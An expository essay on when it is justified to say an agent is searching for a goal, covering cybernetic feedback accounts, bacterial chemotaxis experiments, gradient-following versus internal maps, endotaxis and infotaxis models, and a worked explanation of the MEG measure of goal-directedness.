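# Maps, gradients and internal models: what justifies saying that an agent is searching for a goal

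## What it means to say that an agent is searching for a goal

Biologists, psychologists and engineers often describe behaviour by its goal. They say, for example, that a salmon swims upstream to reach the stream where it hatched, that a bacterium swims towards sugar, or that a robot vacuum cleaner drives back to its charger. These are goal attributions, or statements that an agent's behaviour is directed at a particular outcome. An agent here is anything that acts on its surroundings, whether or not it has a mind.

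Many psychological studies suggest that from a young age humans see purposes where there are none. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, therefore asks whether statements that attribute goals report objective facts, reflect a human bias, or are a useful way of thinking that need not be literally true. The question is more definite when the goal is a place, because one can then ask what led the agent there, whether a map was involved, and who or what held the map.

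### Four robots at one dock

An invented example shows the difficulty. Four robots cross a warehouse floor and stop at the same charging dock. Robot A measures the strength of a radio signal from the dock and moves in whichever direction the signal gets stronger. Robot B stores a floor plan that includes the dock, works out a route on it and drives that route. Robot C follows steering commands from a server, which works out the route using a floor plan that is never stored on C. Robot D follows a painted line that ends at the dock.

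A film of the warehouse would show four machines arriving at the dock, but we couldn't tell from it which of them was searching for the dock. Interfering with the warehouse shows how little the four have in common.

| | Someone moves the dock | Someone switches off the dock's signal | Someone puts a crate in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | Drives to the new place | Has nothing to follow | May get stuck against the crate |
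| Robot B | Drives to the old place, unless its plan changes | Arrives as before | Goes round, if it can sense the crate |
| Robot C | Drives wherever the server's plan puts the dock | Arrives as before | Goes round, if the server learns of the crate |
| Robot D | Drives to the end of the line | Arrives as before | Stops at the crate |

Someone who says that a robot "found the dock" may be making any of four claims. The first is only that the robot arrived, which would also be true if its battery had died and it had rolled down a ramp into the dock. The second is that it tends to arrive despite disturbances. The philosopher Ernest Nagel divided this tendency into plasticity and persistence. Plasticity is the ability to reach an end from different starting points and by different paths, and persistence is the ability to stay on course when something interferes. The third claim is that the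 robot was searching, meaning that its behaviour was directed at finding something, whether or not that thing existed. The fourth is that the robot represented the dock, meaning that some inner state stood for it.

Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for another. Robot B still has the dock on its floor plan when it is switched off, but it isn't searching for anything. A pendulum returns to rest from any starting point, yet nobody thinks it is searching for its resting position.

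### Purpose as feedback

The best-known attempt to define purpose without looking inside the agent came out of wartime engineering. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to work by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device for forecasting where an enemy plane would be when a shell reached it. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they generalised the idea to animals and machines. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the agent stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. They deliberately consider only the agent's inputs and outputs, not its internal organisation.

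"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines purposeful behavior as behavior that "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". "May be interpreted" is a weak phrase, and the paper concedes that the definition is vague. Negative feedback gives it some substance. A system has negative feedback when the gap between its present state and the goal controls what it does next, so that the gap shrinks. A target-seeking torpedo works this way, but a clock does not, because its hands aren't moving towards any final condition. Neither does a gun, which fires just as well at random.

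A machine that corrects its errors can still miss its target if the corrections are too large. Suppose a light-seeking machine points 10 degrees to the right of a lamp. If each correction is half the error, the error falls to 5 degrees, then 2.5, and the machine homes in on the lamp. If each correction is two and a half times the error, the machine swings to 15 degrees left, then 22.5 right, then nearly 34 left, and misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same growing oscillation in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to the mouth. They proposed that controlling such feedback is the cerebellum's main function.

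They also distinguished predictive from non-predictive feedback. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be.

On the feedback account, the cause of the behaviour is an error that exists now. Part of the account's appeal is that this removes the old mystery of how a goal that lies in the future could cause behaviour in the present.

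Robot A fits the account well, since a signal from the dock corrects its path all the way. The others fit less well. Robot D corrects its distance from the painted line, and the dock has no part in the loop, so by this reasoning D's goal is to stay on the line. Robot B steers by walls and pillars and may receive nothing from the dock until it arrives, but according to the 1943 paper, signals from the goal must direct purposeful behaviour at some time. The paper is not quite consistent about this, since it also lists as purposeful a machine that someone has aimed at a lamp it cannot sense. The account is at least incomplete, because it fits A, which has no map, better than B, which has one.

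A definition of goal-directedness that requires only plasticity and persistence, without a feedback mechanism, may be too broad. It would include a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from wherever it is released. In *Function and Teleology*, Garson calls this the problem of vacuousness: almost any system that settles into equilibrium will count as having a goal. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs with a pendulum coming to rest, a difference that is easy to see but hard to define.

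Nagel and the theorist Gerd Sommerhoff answered by requiring that the variables that control the process be independently adjustable. This excludes the ball, because no one can separate its position in the bowl from the push that the slope gives it there, whereas one can cut the wire between robot A's sensor and its motors and leave both in working order. Okasha finds the requirement somewhat obscure. The 1943 version probably excludes the ball anyway, because under it, only things that supply the energy for their own movements can have a purpose.

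### Searching for what is not there

A hungry rat can search a maze for food when there is none there. On the feedback account, behaviour has food as its goal only when signals from the food correct it. With no food there are no signals, so the account wrongly implies that the rat is not searching for food. This problem is different from the one raised by the ball in the bowl. Garson calls it the problem of goal-failure and credits it to, among others, the philosopher Israel Scheffler, who raised it in 1959. Okasha gives the case of a salmon swimming home to a stream that has dried up, and concludes that feedback alone cannot define goal-directedness.

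A defender of feedback might reply that the signals need not come from the goal itself. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mistakes in action* that living things generally start and stop an action in response to markers for goals and conditions, rather than the goals and conditions themselves. Blood platelets begin to form a clot when a vessel is injured, but they have no receptor for injury. They respond to a short repeated sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that injury reliably exposes. A marker can be present without the thing it marks, and then the system makes a mistake. So the rat may be following a stale smell, and the salmon may be following the scent of the river below its vanished stream.

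This explains how the search starts, but it also raises the question of why we should say that the goal is the food rather than the smell. If someone moves robot A's transmitter to an empty corner, A drives to the corner and stops. One observer could say that A was searching for the dock and failed, and another that it was searching for the signal and succeeded, because A's path fits both descriptions.

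Okasha discusses a real biological case of this kind, taken from the philosopher Larry Wright, in which freshwater plankton move up and down through the water each day. Experiments with artificial lamps can show that the movement keeps the light around them roughly constant, and Wright took that to be its goal. But light is only correlated with what matters to the plankton's survival. Wright thought the benefit was a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks it more likely that the movement helps them avoid predators.

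Another reply is that the rat would have stopped and eaten if there had been food, and that may be enough to make food its goal. It helps to treat a goal as an outcome rather than an object. *Goals and targets*, a paper on how infants understand action, defines a goal as an outcome to which an action is directed, and allows such outcomes to be merely possible. Eating is a possible outcome of the rat's search whether or not the maze contains food. Okasha grants that hypothetical behaviour may help, but he thinks behaviour leaves the goal so underdetermined that it is better to stop defining goals by behaviour and look inside the agent.

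In the 1970s, the philosophers Edward Manier and Fred Adams both argued that a feedback system is goal-directed because an internal representation of the goal state governs it. The agent compares the represented state with its actual state and acts to close the gap, which it can do even when the food or stream it is searching for is gone. This account requires an explanation of what a representation is, and Garson warns that the explanation could be circular. Many philosophers explain representation in terms of function, so a theory that explains function by goals and goals by representation must avoid explaining representation by function.

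Hill and colleagues object to defining goal-directedness by a particular inner mechanism. They say that being goal-directed is not the same as having a goal, and that such a definition uses philosophy to settle a question biologists should answer by experiment. Birds build nests whether they do so by a few simple rules or with the help of memory and learning.

The missing-goal objection therefore defeats the idea that the goal must be an object that steers the agent, but it does not show that every searching agent represents what it is searching for. The appeal to hypothetical behaviour, whatever its weaknesses, still stands. Some goals do seem to require representation. People have spent years trying to build perpetual motion machines, for example, and their behaviour cannot converge on an outcome that the laws of physics forbid.

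The objection also suggests that searching, unlike merely going somewhere, involves trying other places when the goal is missing from the first. If someone removes the dock, robot B drives to the empty spot and stops, which is hard to call a search. We could call it one if B then tried other corners of the warehouse until it reached a dock.

### Achieving, seeking and being directed

The ethologist David McFarland, in his book *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs*, distinguished three kinds of system that people conflate when they talk loosely about goals. A goal-achieving system registers that it has reached the goal state, but nothing in it steers towards that state. An example would be a robot that wanders at random and stops when its charging contacts close. A goal-seeking system moves towards the goal state without representing it, as a marble in a bowl moves towards the bottom. A goal-directed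 system represents the goal state, and this representation guides its behaviour.

McFarland's labels do not match ordinary English. The marble counts as goal-seeking, though nobody would say it is searching. Many people would, however, describe the robot that wanders until it meets a dock as searching. In his scheme, robot A is goal-seeking, robot B is goal-directed, and robot D is goal-seeking with respect to the line. Robot C is harder to classify because the representation that guides it is on the server.

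In *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (McFarland, Montefiore and colleagues, 1989), McFarland himself questioned whether the science of animal behaviour needs the idea of goal-directedness, and the philosopher Alan Montefiore replied that no one can explain the meaningful use of language without it. Okasha reports McFarland's more radical view that even human behaviour is not really goal-directed, and traces it to a disbelief in mental representation. Few people are likely to accept that view. If inner representations cause much of what people do, then shared ancestry and similar brains are good reasons to expect that they also cause much of what some other animals do.

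Philosophers now often use only two categories of goal-directedness, implicit and explicit. A system is implicitly goal-directed if its own adjustments bring it to the same outcome across a range of starting points and disturbances. It is explicitly goal-directed if it also represents the goal state and that representation helps to produce the behaviour. Some recent work develops the implicit kind without appealing to representation. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, treat goals as transient attractors, temporary states towards which an organism's sensing and moving tend to settle.

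The two kinds can look alike from outside. Okasha, drawing on work by Louise Barrett, reports that experiments found *Portia* spiders hunt by a rule much simpler than planning, in which the spider chooses its direction at each moment by whether there are horizontal lines in its field of vision. The behaviour still looks like planning, because the spiders appear to scan the terrain before setting off and take detours round obstacles, even when the detour takes the prey out of sight.

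Experiments can also provide evidence of explicit goals. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed a test in which a rat learns to press a lever for food and is then conditioned to stop valuing the food. A rat that was pressing for the sake of the food should now stop, so one that keeps pressing is acting from habit. Dickinson also required that the animal be able to learn which action brings the reward. Okasha considers this requirement too demanding, and doubts that any explicit list of behavioural criteria will settle every case. Daniel Dennett, whose "intentional stance" treats the attribution of beliefs and goals as a way to predict behaviour, denies that there is a sharp line to find.

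### Gradients, maps and models

A gradient is how a quantity, such as the concentration of a chemical or the strength of a signal, changes from place to place. Gradient-following means moving so that a locally sensed quantity rises or falls, which requires no record of where anything is. Robot A and bacteria in a sugar solution both follow gradients.

A map is a structure whose parts and their relations stand for places and the spatial relations between them. Robot B has an internal map, which is inside the agent and guides its behaviour. Researchers who study animals call this a cognitive map. The server's floor plan is an external map for robot C. A supervisor who watches the warehouse with her own floor plan has an observer's map. It may help her understand where the robots are going, but it does not guide any of them.

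A map is a kind of representation, which means that it stands for something and can be wrong. If someone moves the dock, robot B's plan is wrong because it still shows the dock in the old place. Representations need not be conscious, and most of those that cognitive scientists describe are not. The light sensor under robot D is a detector, a simpler device that responds reliably to one condition, the presence of paint, and does not represent where one place is relative to another.

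An internal model is a structure inside an agent that represents how an environment is arranged or how it changes. An internal map is an internal model of a spatial layout. A cat that runs to where a mouse is about to be may have an internal model of how mice move, or it may be using a rule as simple as the spider's.

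## How an agent can reach a target by following a gradient

*Escherichia coli* is a bacterium about two micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) long that lives in the human gut. It swims towards some chemicals and away from others, a behaviour called chemotaxis. It cannot steer, so at any moment it can only keep going in its present direction or stop and set off in a new, more or less random one.

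### Runs and tumbles

The cell swims by rotating about six thin helical filaments. When its motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell along a gently curved path, called a run. When the motors turn clockwise, the filaments work independently and the cell tumbles, jerking about in place, before it runs again. *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Berg, 1988) reports that runs up a gradient of an attractive chemical last longer than usual, while runs down the gradient do not. The cell's path is therefore a random walk biased up the gradient.

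The evidence for this came from a microscope that the physicist Howard Berg built to follow one cell at a time. A swimming bacterium normally leaves a microscope's focus in a fraction of a second, so Berg's moved the container to keep the cell in place and recorded the movements. In 1972 Berg and Douglas Brown used it to track *E. coli* in three dimensions, taking 12.6 readings a second. Lecuit reproduces their paper in *Cellular Motility*.

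They first tracked 35 cells, for a total of 20 minutes, in a solution with no gradient. The cells swam at about 14 micrometres a second. Runs lasted 0.86 seconds on average and tumbles 0.14 seconds. A run that had already lasted two seconds was no more likely to end in the next moment than one that had lasted half a second. A tumble changed a cell's direction by 68 degrees on average, whereas choosing the new direction at random would have given an average of 90. Mutants that swam well but showed no chemotaxis had runs of 6.3 seconds on average.

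Berg and Brown then let an amino acid, either serine or aspartate, diffuse out of a fine glass tube near the cells. Serine lengthens runs even when its concentration is the same everywhere, so for comparison they estimated how long the runs would have been at the same concentrations without a gradient.

| | Mean run up the gradient | Mean run down the gradient | Mean run expected without a gradient |
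|---|---|---|---|
| Serine | 2.19 s | 1.40 s | 1.45 to 1.48 s |
| Aspartate | 1.07 s | 0.80 s | 0.82 s |

Runs up the gradient were longer than they would have been without it, while runs down it were about the same length. Little can be inferred from a single run, since the standard deviation of the upward runs in serine was 3.43 seconds, which is more than their mean. The cells showed no sign of steering, as the direction they took after a tumble did not depend on the direction of the gradient. Berg and Brown estimated that the cells drifted up the gradient at about 2 micrometres a second in serine and 0.9 in aspartate, but this estimate depends on an assumption about how run length varies with the angle of the run.

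The cells appear to respond to improvement but not to decline. Berg, who calls *E. coli* an "optimist", attributes this to a threshold that a decline has to pass before the cell reacts. The simulation in *Quantitative Modeling of Escherichia coli Chemotactic Motion in Environments Varying in Space* reproduces the asymmetry with the same mechanism for both directions, so it doesn't require two separate sensing mechanisms.

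### What the cell stores, and for how long

To lengthen the right runs, a cell must detect that the concentration is rising. It might compare the concentrations at its two ends, or the present concentration with an earlier one. Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, used a calculation to explain why comparing the two ends would be difficult. Bacteria respond strongly to gradients so gentle that the concentration differs between the two ends of a cell by only one part in 10,000. At a low concentration that still attracts them, a small sample of fluid at either end would contain about 60 molecules, and chance alone would make that number vary by about 8, which is more than a thousand times the difference between the ends.

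Their experiment removed the spatial gradient. They mixed *Salmonella typhimurium*, a relative of *E. coli*, with a second solution so quickly that the serine concentration around the bacteria changed within about 0.2 seconds. They began watching about half a second after the flow stopped, when the serine concentration was the same everywhere. Cells that compared the concentration at their two ends would have found no difference and swum normally, so any unusual swimming would mean that the cells had retained some trace of the earlier concentration.

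After the concentration jumped from zero to 0.76 millimoles per litre, the bacteria swam unusually smoothly. After some increases, they took up to five minutes to return to normal. When the concentration dropped from 1 to 0.24, they tumbled often and changed direction erratically, and took 12 seconds to recover. Mixing two solutions of the same concentration had no effect, so turbulence did not cause the changes in swimming. In a blind test with 15 cases, two observers correctly identified every rise, fall and control from the swimming alone.

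Macnab and Koshland concluded that the bacteria have a rudimentary "memory", but left open whether the resemblance to nervous systems was more than formal. To illustrate the advantage of this memory, they supposed that it lasted a minute. A cell swimming at 30 micrometres a second would then compare places about 2 millimetres apart, roughly 1,000 times its own length.

Later measurements showed that the memory is much shorter. The recovery times of minutes came from changes far larger and more sudden than any a bacterium meets in nature, which had overloaded the cell's response. Berg describes experiments in which researchers fixed *E. coli* cells to glass by a single filament, gave them brief, small pulses of aspartate and recorded which way the cells spun. For about one second after a pulse, the motor was more likely than usual to turn in the running direction, and for the next three seconds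 it was less likely than usual to do so. The two effects were equal in size, and after four seconds the pulse no longer affected the motor.

From this one can work out how the cell responds to any small change. Roughly,

change in the tendency to run ∝ (mean concentration over the last 1 second) − (mean concentration over the 3 seconds before that).

Suppose the concentration has been rising by 2 units a second and now stands at 100. The mean over the last second is 99 and the mean over the three seconds before is 95. The difference is 4, so the cell becomes less likely to tumble. In a uniform solution the two means are equal, whether the concentration is 100 or 1,000, and the cell tumbles as often as usual. If the concentration jumps from 100 to 101 and stays there, the difference is 1 after one second, 0.5 after two and a half seconds and zero after four. This return to normal under a constant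 stimulus is called adaptation, and it lets the cell detect small changes against very different background concentrations.

The slow half of the comparison depends on chemical tags called methyl groups, which enzymes add to and remove from the cell's receptors. Mutants without these enzymes show the first second of the response but not the three seconds that follow. The cell therefore stores the state of its receptors, which lags behind the present concentration. This state is not a map, because nothing in it represents a place, a direction or a distance, whether or not adaptation amounts to an internal model. The cell can't keep its heading for long either, because the random jostling of water molecules can turn it by 90 degrees within 10 seconds.

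In 1974 Brown and Berg tested the comparison over time in another way. They used enzymes to produce an attractant, glutamate, throughout a solution, so that its concentration rose at the same rate everywhere. No direction led to more glutamate than any other, but Berg reports that every run became longer, as if each cell were swimming toward a higher concentration.

Some bacteria can sense a gradient without moving. *Individual bacterial cells can use spatial sensing of chemical gradients* reports that some bacteria that crawl over surfaces compare concentrations along their own bodies. They travel slowly, so the concentration around them changes little from one moment to the next. They don't need to remember earlier concentrations, and they also have no map.

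### How a map can produce a gradient

Gradient-following can fail when the quantity that the agent senses does not lead all the way to the target. For example, suppose an agent moves through a five-by-five grid, one cell at a time, either horizontally or vertically. Each cell is labelled (column, row). The agent starts at (1,3) and the goal is at (5,3), but walls block (3,2), (4,2), (4,3), (4,4) and (3,4).

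If there were no walls, the goal would be four moves away. Suppose the agent tries to reduce this distance, which ignores the walls, with every move. It goes to (2,3), where the distance is 3, and then to (3,3), where it is 2. It gets stuck there because walls block three sides and the only way out leads back to a cell with a greater distance. Mathematicians call this a local minimum. To escape, the agent would have to make three moves in a row that took it further from the goal by this measure. Occasional random moves, like a bacterium's tumbles, could eventually get it out with some luck.

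We can instead measure distance around the walls. The goal cell gets a 0, every open cell next to it gets a 1, every unnumbered open cell next to a 1 gets a 2, and so on until the grid is full.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Row 4 | 7 | 6 | wall | wall | 1 |
| Row 3 | 8 (start) | 7 | 8 | wall | 0 (goal) |
| Row 2 | 7 | 6 | wall | wall | 1 |
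| Row 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The start now has the value 8, and so does the dead end at (3,3). An agent that always moves to a lower number reaches the goal in eight steps, for example through (2,3), (2,2), (2,1), (3,1), (4,1), (5,1) and (5,2). Only the numbers have changed; the agent follows the same rule as before and looks only one cell ahead.

Working out these numbers requires a map of the goal and all the walls, but descending them doesn't. If somebody painted the numbers on the floor, an agent that could read only the nearest ones would reach the goal just as fast. An agent could also store the layout and work out the numbers itself, in which case it would be following a gradient and using an internal map at the same time. Following a gradient is therefore no evidence that an agent lacks a map.

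A real chemical can sometimes replace the map. Suppose that sugar seeps out at the goal, spreads between adjacent open cells and slowly breaks down everywhere. Once the levels settle, every cell except the goal must receive a net inflow from its open neighbours to replace the sugar that breaks down, so it must contain less sugar than their average. At least one neighbour therefore contains more sugar than the cell itself, and an agent that always moves to the neighbour with the most sugar cannot get stuck. This works because the walls that block the agent also block the sugar. A signal that passes through walls, such as robot A's radio signal, can lead the agent into the dead end.

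### A virtual odour

An animal may want to return to places that have no smell, such as a source of water or the way out of a burrow. *Endotaxis* proposes that a brain could guide the animal there by producing an internal signal that behaves like an odour and passing it to the system that already tracks real odours. It presents a model of this neural circuit and tests it in simulations.

The circuit contains "point cells", which each fire when the animal is in one particular place, and each point cell excites one "map cell". When the animal walks from one place to the next, the two corresponding map cells fire in quick succession and the connection between them strengthens. After enough exploring, the pattern of connections matches the layout of the maze. Map cell activity is then strongest for the animal's current position and weakens along the paths leading away from it.

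When the animal finds water, a "goal cell" for water stores the pattern of map-cell activity at that place. Later, the goal cell's output depends on how much the present pattern overlaps with the stored one. The overlap shrinks with distance from the water, measured along the paths as in the second numbering of the grid. The animal samples this output for each neighbouring place and moves to where it is highest. It therefore goes up a gradient of virtual odour, whereas the agent in the grid went down a gradient of distance.

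The map cells' gain, γ, is how strongly they amplify their inputs. When the gain is low, the signal is roughly proportional to γ^d, where d is the number of steps to the goal, so distant goals are hard to follow. If the signal fell to a third of its value at each step, then eight steps away it would be about 1/6,500 as strong as at the goal, and noise in the neurons would mask it. Raising the gain extends the range, but too high a gain produces false peaks where the agent gets stuck. The problem at the dead end at (3,3) can thus also arise inside the agent, even though the map is correct.

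Simulated agents took the shortest route to goals about nine steps away when noise was 1 per cent of the maximum signal. In a branching maze copied from an experiment with mice, they reached the goal about 100 times faster than by wandering at random. When a shortcut was added to a ring-shaped maze, the signal changed as soon as the agent had crossed it once, and the route shortened from five steps to three. The bacterium has no comparable ability, because its four-second record contains no information about which places connect.

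Reviewers for the journal *eLife* judged the evidence for the conceptual claim convincing, but noted that its relationship to similar hypotheses could be clearer. The simulations show that such a circuit would work, but not that any animal has it. Real mice in the maze took direct routes home that they had never travelled before. The model can reproduce this, but other models might too. The basic version of the model also cannot unlearn a passage that has caved in.

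### Searching without a gradient

There may be no usable gradient in moving air or water. Turbulence breaks an odour into scattered patches, so a moth far from its mate smells her only now and then, and the concentration at any moment doesn't reliably indicate her direction. *‘Infotaxis’ as a strategy for searching without gradients* (Vergassola, Villermaux and Shraiman, 2007) proposes an algorithm for searching in such conditions.

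The searcher keeps a map of the probability that each place contains the source. Each whiff of odour changes these probabilities, and so does each moment without one, because a nearby source upwind would probably have produced a whiff. To update the map, the searcher needs a model of how often an odour should reach it from a source at each place. It then moves to wherever it expects to learn most about the source's position.

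An infotactic searcher makes the move it expects to be most informative, which may not take it to the likeliest place. Suppose that the source is equally likely to be in any of four places. The searcher then has 2 bits of uncertainty, equivalent to two yes-or-no questions. Looking in one place has a one-in-four chance of finding the source and otherwise leaves three possibilities, so the expected gain is about 0.8 bits. Suppose that the searcher could instead move to a spot where a single sniff would rule out two of the four places, a gain of exactly 1 bit. An infotactic searcher would choose the sniff, although it has no chance of finding the source there. When the odour is strong and steady, however, the most informative move is often up the gradient.

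Boris Shraiman explained to Scientific American, in *Helping Bomb-Sniffers Make Sense of Scents*, that landing on the source establishes where it is. An algorithm that pursues only information therefore still tends to reach its target.

An agent using endotaxis has a map that supplies a gradient leading back to a goal it has already visited. In infotaxis the agent doesn't know where the goal is, so its map records how likely the goal is to be in each place. Even if there is no source to find, the agent still has this map and looks in one place after another as the probabilities change. Infotaxis is the clearest case so far of an agent that represents what it is searching for.

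Infotaxis produces zigzag paths like those of moths, but simpler rules might too. *Reactive searching and infotaxis in odor source localization* describes a robot carrying a moth's antenna, which its builders could run on infotaxis or on fixed sequences of movements that involve no map, such as surging upwind after a whiff and then spiralling. So we can't conclude from their zigzags that moths have probability maps, just as a *Portia* spider's path may look planned without being planned.

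### Whether the bacterium is searching

Saying that a bacterium "found" some sugar is as ambiguous as saying that a robot found the dock, because arrival alone is weak evidence of searching. In experiments by the biologist Julius Adler, which Lecuit also reproduces, about 3,000 bacteria an hour wandered into a glass tube that contained nothing to attract them.

The tracking experiments support the stronger claim that bacteria tend to reach higher concentrations of sugar, even when they start in different directions and water molecules keep knocking them off course. An individual cell may still fail. The experiments do not support the claim that the cell represents where the sugar is. Its receptors carry information about whether conditions have recently improved, and that information would be the same for a source in any direction.

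People can reasonably disagree about whether the bacterium is searching. One reason to say it is searching is that *Endotaxis* describes trial and error as the search strategy common to all chemotaxis, from bacteria to dogs casting from side to side for a trail. The bacterium tries a direction, keeps to it for longer if conditions improve, and otherwise soon tries another. It does this even when there is nothing to find. If searching only means moving in a way that samples different places and favours the better ones, then the bacterium is searching, and a map would only make its search more efficient.

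The argument against saying that the bacterium is searching is that a searching agent must have something in it that distinguishes a target still to be found from one already reached, and the bacterium lacks this. Once a cell has adapted to a uniform solution of aspartate, its runs are as long as those of a cell that has never met any, so it behaves the same whether it has found aspartate or there is none to find. It also keeps no record of places it has already tried, so it may go straight back to one. A defender could reply that some searches have no natural end. For example, an animal that lives on scattered food has good reason to keep looking after each meal.

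It is also unclear what the bacterium would be searching for. Adler found that mutants unable to digest the sugar galactose still swam towards it, while normal bacteria were not attracted to glycerol or pyruvate, both of which they can use as food. The bacteria react to particular chemicals, whether or not they can use them. The target is also not always the highest level of something. *Behaviors and Strategies of Bacterial Navigation in Chemical and Nonchemical Gradients* reports that *E. coli* uses the same signalling system to move towards intermediate temperatures and acidity levels.

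The objection from adaptation seems too demanding, because it makes searching depend on recognising success, which a searcher may be unable to do. It is reasonable to say that the bacterium is searching for higher concentrations of certain chemicals. Saying that it is searching for food adds a claim about why this behaviour evolved, and saying that it is searching for the particular crumb the sugar is spreading from goes beyond what these experiments found in the cell.

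## Inferring a goal from behaviour and the observer's own map

Robot A has only the dock's signal to guide it. When a supervisor watching it on a screen says it is heading for the dock, she is relying on her own floor plan, which shows the dock in front of the robot. If the plan were out of date and showed a drinks machine there, she would see the same movements and say the robot was heading for the drinks machine.

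She needs the plan to see both what lies along the robot's path and which other paths it could have taken. A robot in a corridor with one exit will reach whatever is at the end, so its movement is poor evidence of a goal. Her statement is still useful for predicting that the robot will stop at the dock, but it doesn't justify concluding that the robot also has a map.

### The intentional stance

According to Dennett's intentional stance, we are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. We could in principle predict robot B's route from the voltages in its circuits or from its program, but it is much easier to assume that it wants to reach the dock and believes that the dock is where its plan shows it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes the stance as one level of explanation among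 others, which people use when a system is too complex to explain by its physics or its design.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that low temperatures make food scarce. Someone who describes the bear this way can anticipate how it might behave as the climate changes.

One could object that this credits the bear with something only the observer knows, since the bear may simply respond to the cold. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They conclude that an agent's goal need not be wholly inside it, because the environment partly determines the goal. But one could equally say that the mouse is searching for yellow things and that only the observer knows they are cheese.

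A defender of Dennett can reply that the two descriptions make different predictions. If someone puts a bar of yellow soap in the maze and the mouse runs to it, "wants cheese" is a poor predictor, and by Dennett's standard we should drop it. This is a good reply, but it makes the attribution depend on situations the observer may never have seen. Until someone tries the soap, both descriptions predict equally well, and if we say the mouse wants cheese, we may be crediting it with a distinction it cannot make.

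### Scoring an attribution

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies Dennett's criterion. Its measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better one can predict an agent's choices by assuming that the agent has a certain goal than by guessing at random.

To calculate it, the observer first writes the goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. An agent may pursue a goal badly, so she considers every average utility that an agent could achieve, from the worst to the best. For each one she works out the most random pattern of behaviour that achieves it, so that she assumes nothing about the agent except how well it does. She then finds which of these patterns best predicts the agent's actual choices, and subtracts the score of a random guess:

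MEG = max over p of E[ Σ ( log₂ p(d | s) − log₂ (1/n) ) ]

Here d is a choice, s is what the agent senses when it makes that choice, and n is the number of options it has. The possible values of p are the patterns of behaviour that the observer worked out. The sum runs over the agent's successive choices, and E is the average over what the agent actually does. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms. With base-2 logarithms, the score is in bits, and a single choice between two options can score at most 1 bit.

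They apply the measure to a mouse that can tell whether the cheese is to its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The pattern that best predicts this mouse gives an 80 per cent probability of going towards the cheese. Its average log probability is 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2, which is −0.72. A random guess gets −1, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.28 bits. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 1 bit, and one that chose at random would score 0.

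Suppose an agent always turns east at two-way junctions, although it can smell which way the cheese is. An observer who doesn't know this rule compares two attributions.

| Junctions where the cheese is to the east | "Wants cheese", bits per choice | "Goes east", bits per choice |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1 |
| 90 per cent | 0.53 | 1 |
| Half | 0 | 1 |
| None | 1 | 1 |

If the cheese is always east, the agent's behaviour gives no reason to prefer "wants cheese" or "goes east" as an explanation, however long the observer watches. If the cheese is west in half the trials and the agent still always goes east, "wants cheese" predicts its choices no better than a coin toss, while "goes east" predicts every turn.

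The bottom row looks wrong because an agent that never gets any cheese scores as highly for wanting it as one that always does. The measure gives higher scores to more predictable behaviour, and an agent that reliably avoids something is as predictable as one that reliably seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest making the score negative for any agent that does worse than chance, which would change the bottom score for "wants cheese" to −1.

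The scores also depend on what the observer thinks the agent can sense. If the agent could not smell the cheese, and the cheese was east at 90 per cent of junctions, always turning east would be the best way to get cheese. "Wants cheese" would then score a full bit instead of 0.53. An observer who wrongly assumes that the agent knows as much about the cheese as she does will get the wrong score, so the objection to Dennett's bear applies to the formula too.

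This comparison unfairly favours "goes east" because, as MacDermott and colleagues note, any agent whose choices are fully predictable can get the highest score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. They avoid this by scoring goals that concern the agent's surroundings instead of its own actions, but the observer still has to decide which features of the surroundings to consider. To calculate the score, she also has to know what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. A recording alone doesn't show this, so she needs access to the maze or a good enough map of it.

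### Whether the score is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, not a property that the system has by itself. They support this with several variations on the example of a mouse and its cheese.

If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random is as good as the best strategy. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition, unless qualified, makes every agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. But MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect, so the formula does not have this consequence. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the proof in a footnote, but reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in a maze without cheese, so all behaviours there are equally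 goal-directed towards cheese. The behaviours are equal, but only in the sense that none of them provides evidence of the goal.

In the empty maze, a hungry mouse that checks every dead end in turn also scores 0 for wanting cheese, though it may well be searching for some. The missing-goal objection to the feedback account therefore applies here too. MacDermott and colleagues treat their score as a measure of evidence and warn that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. Here, we can get the evidence by putting the same mouse in a maze that contains cheese.

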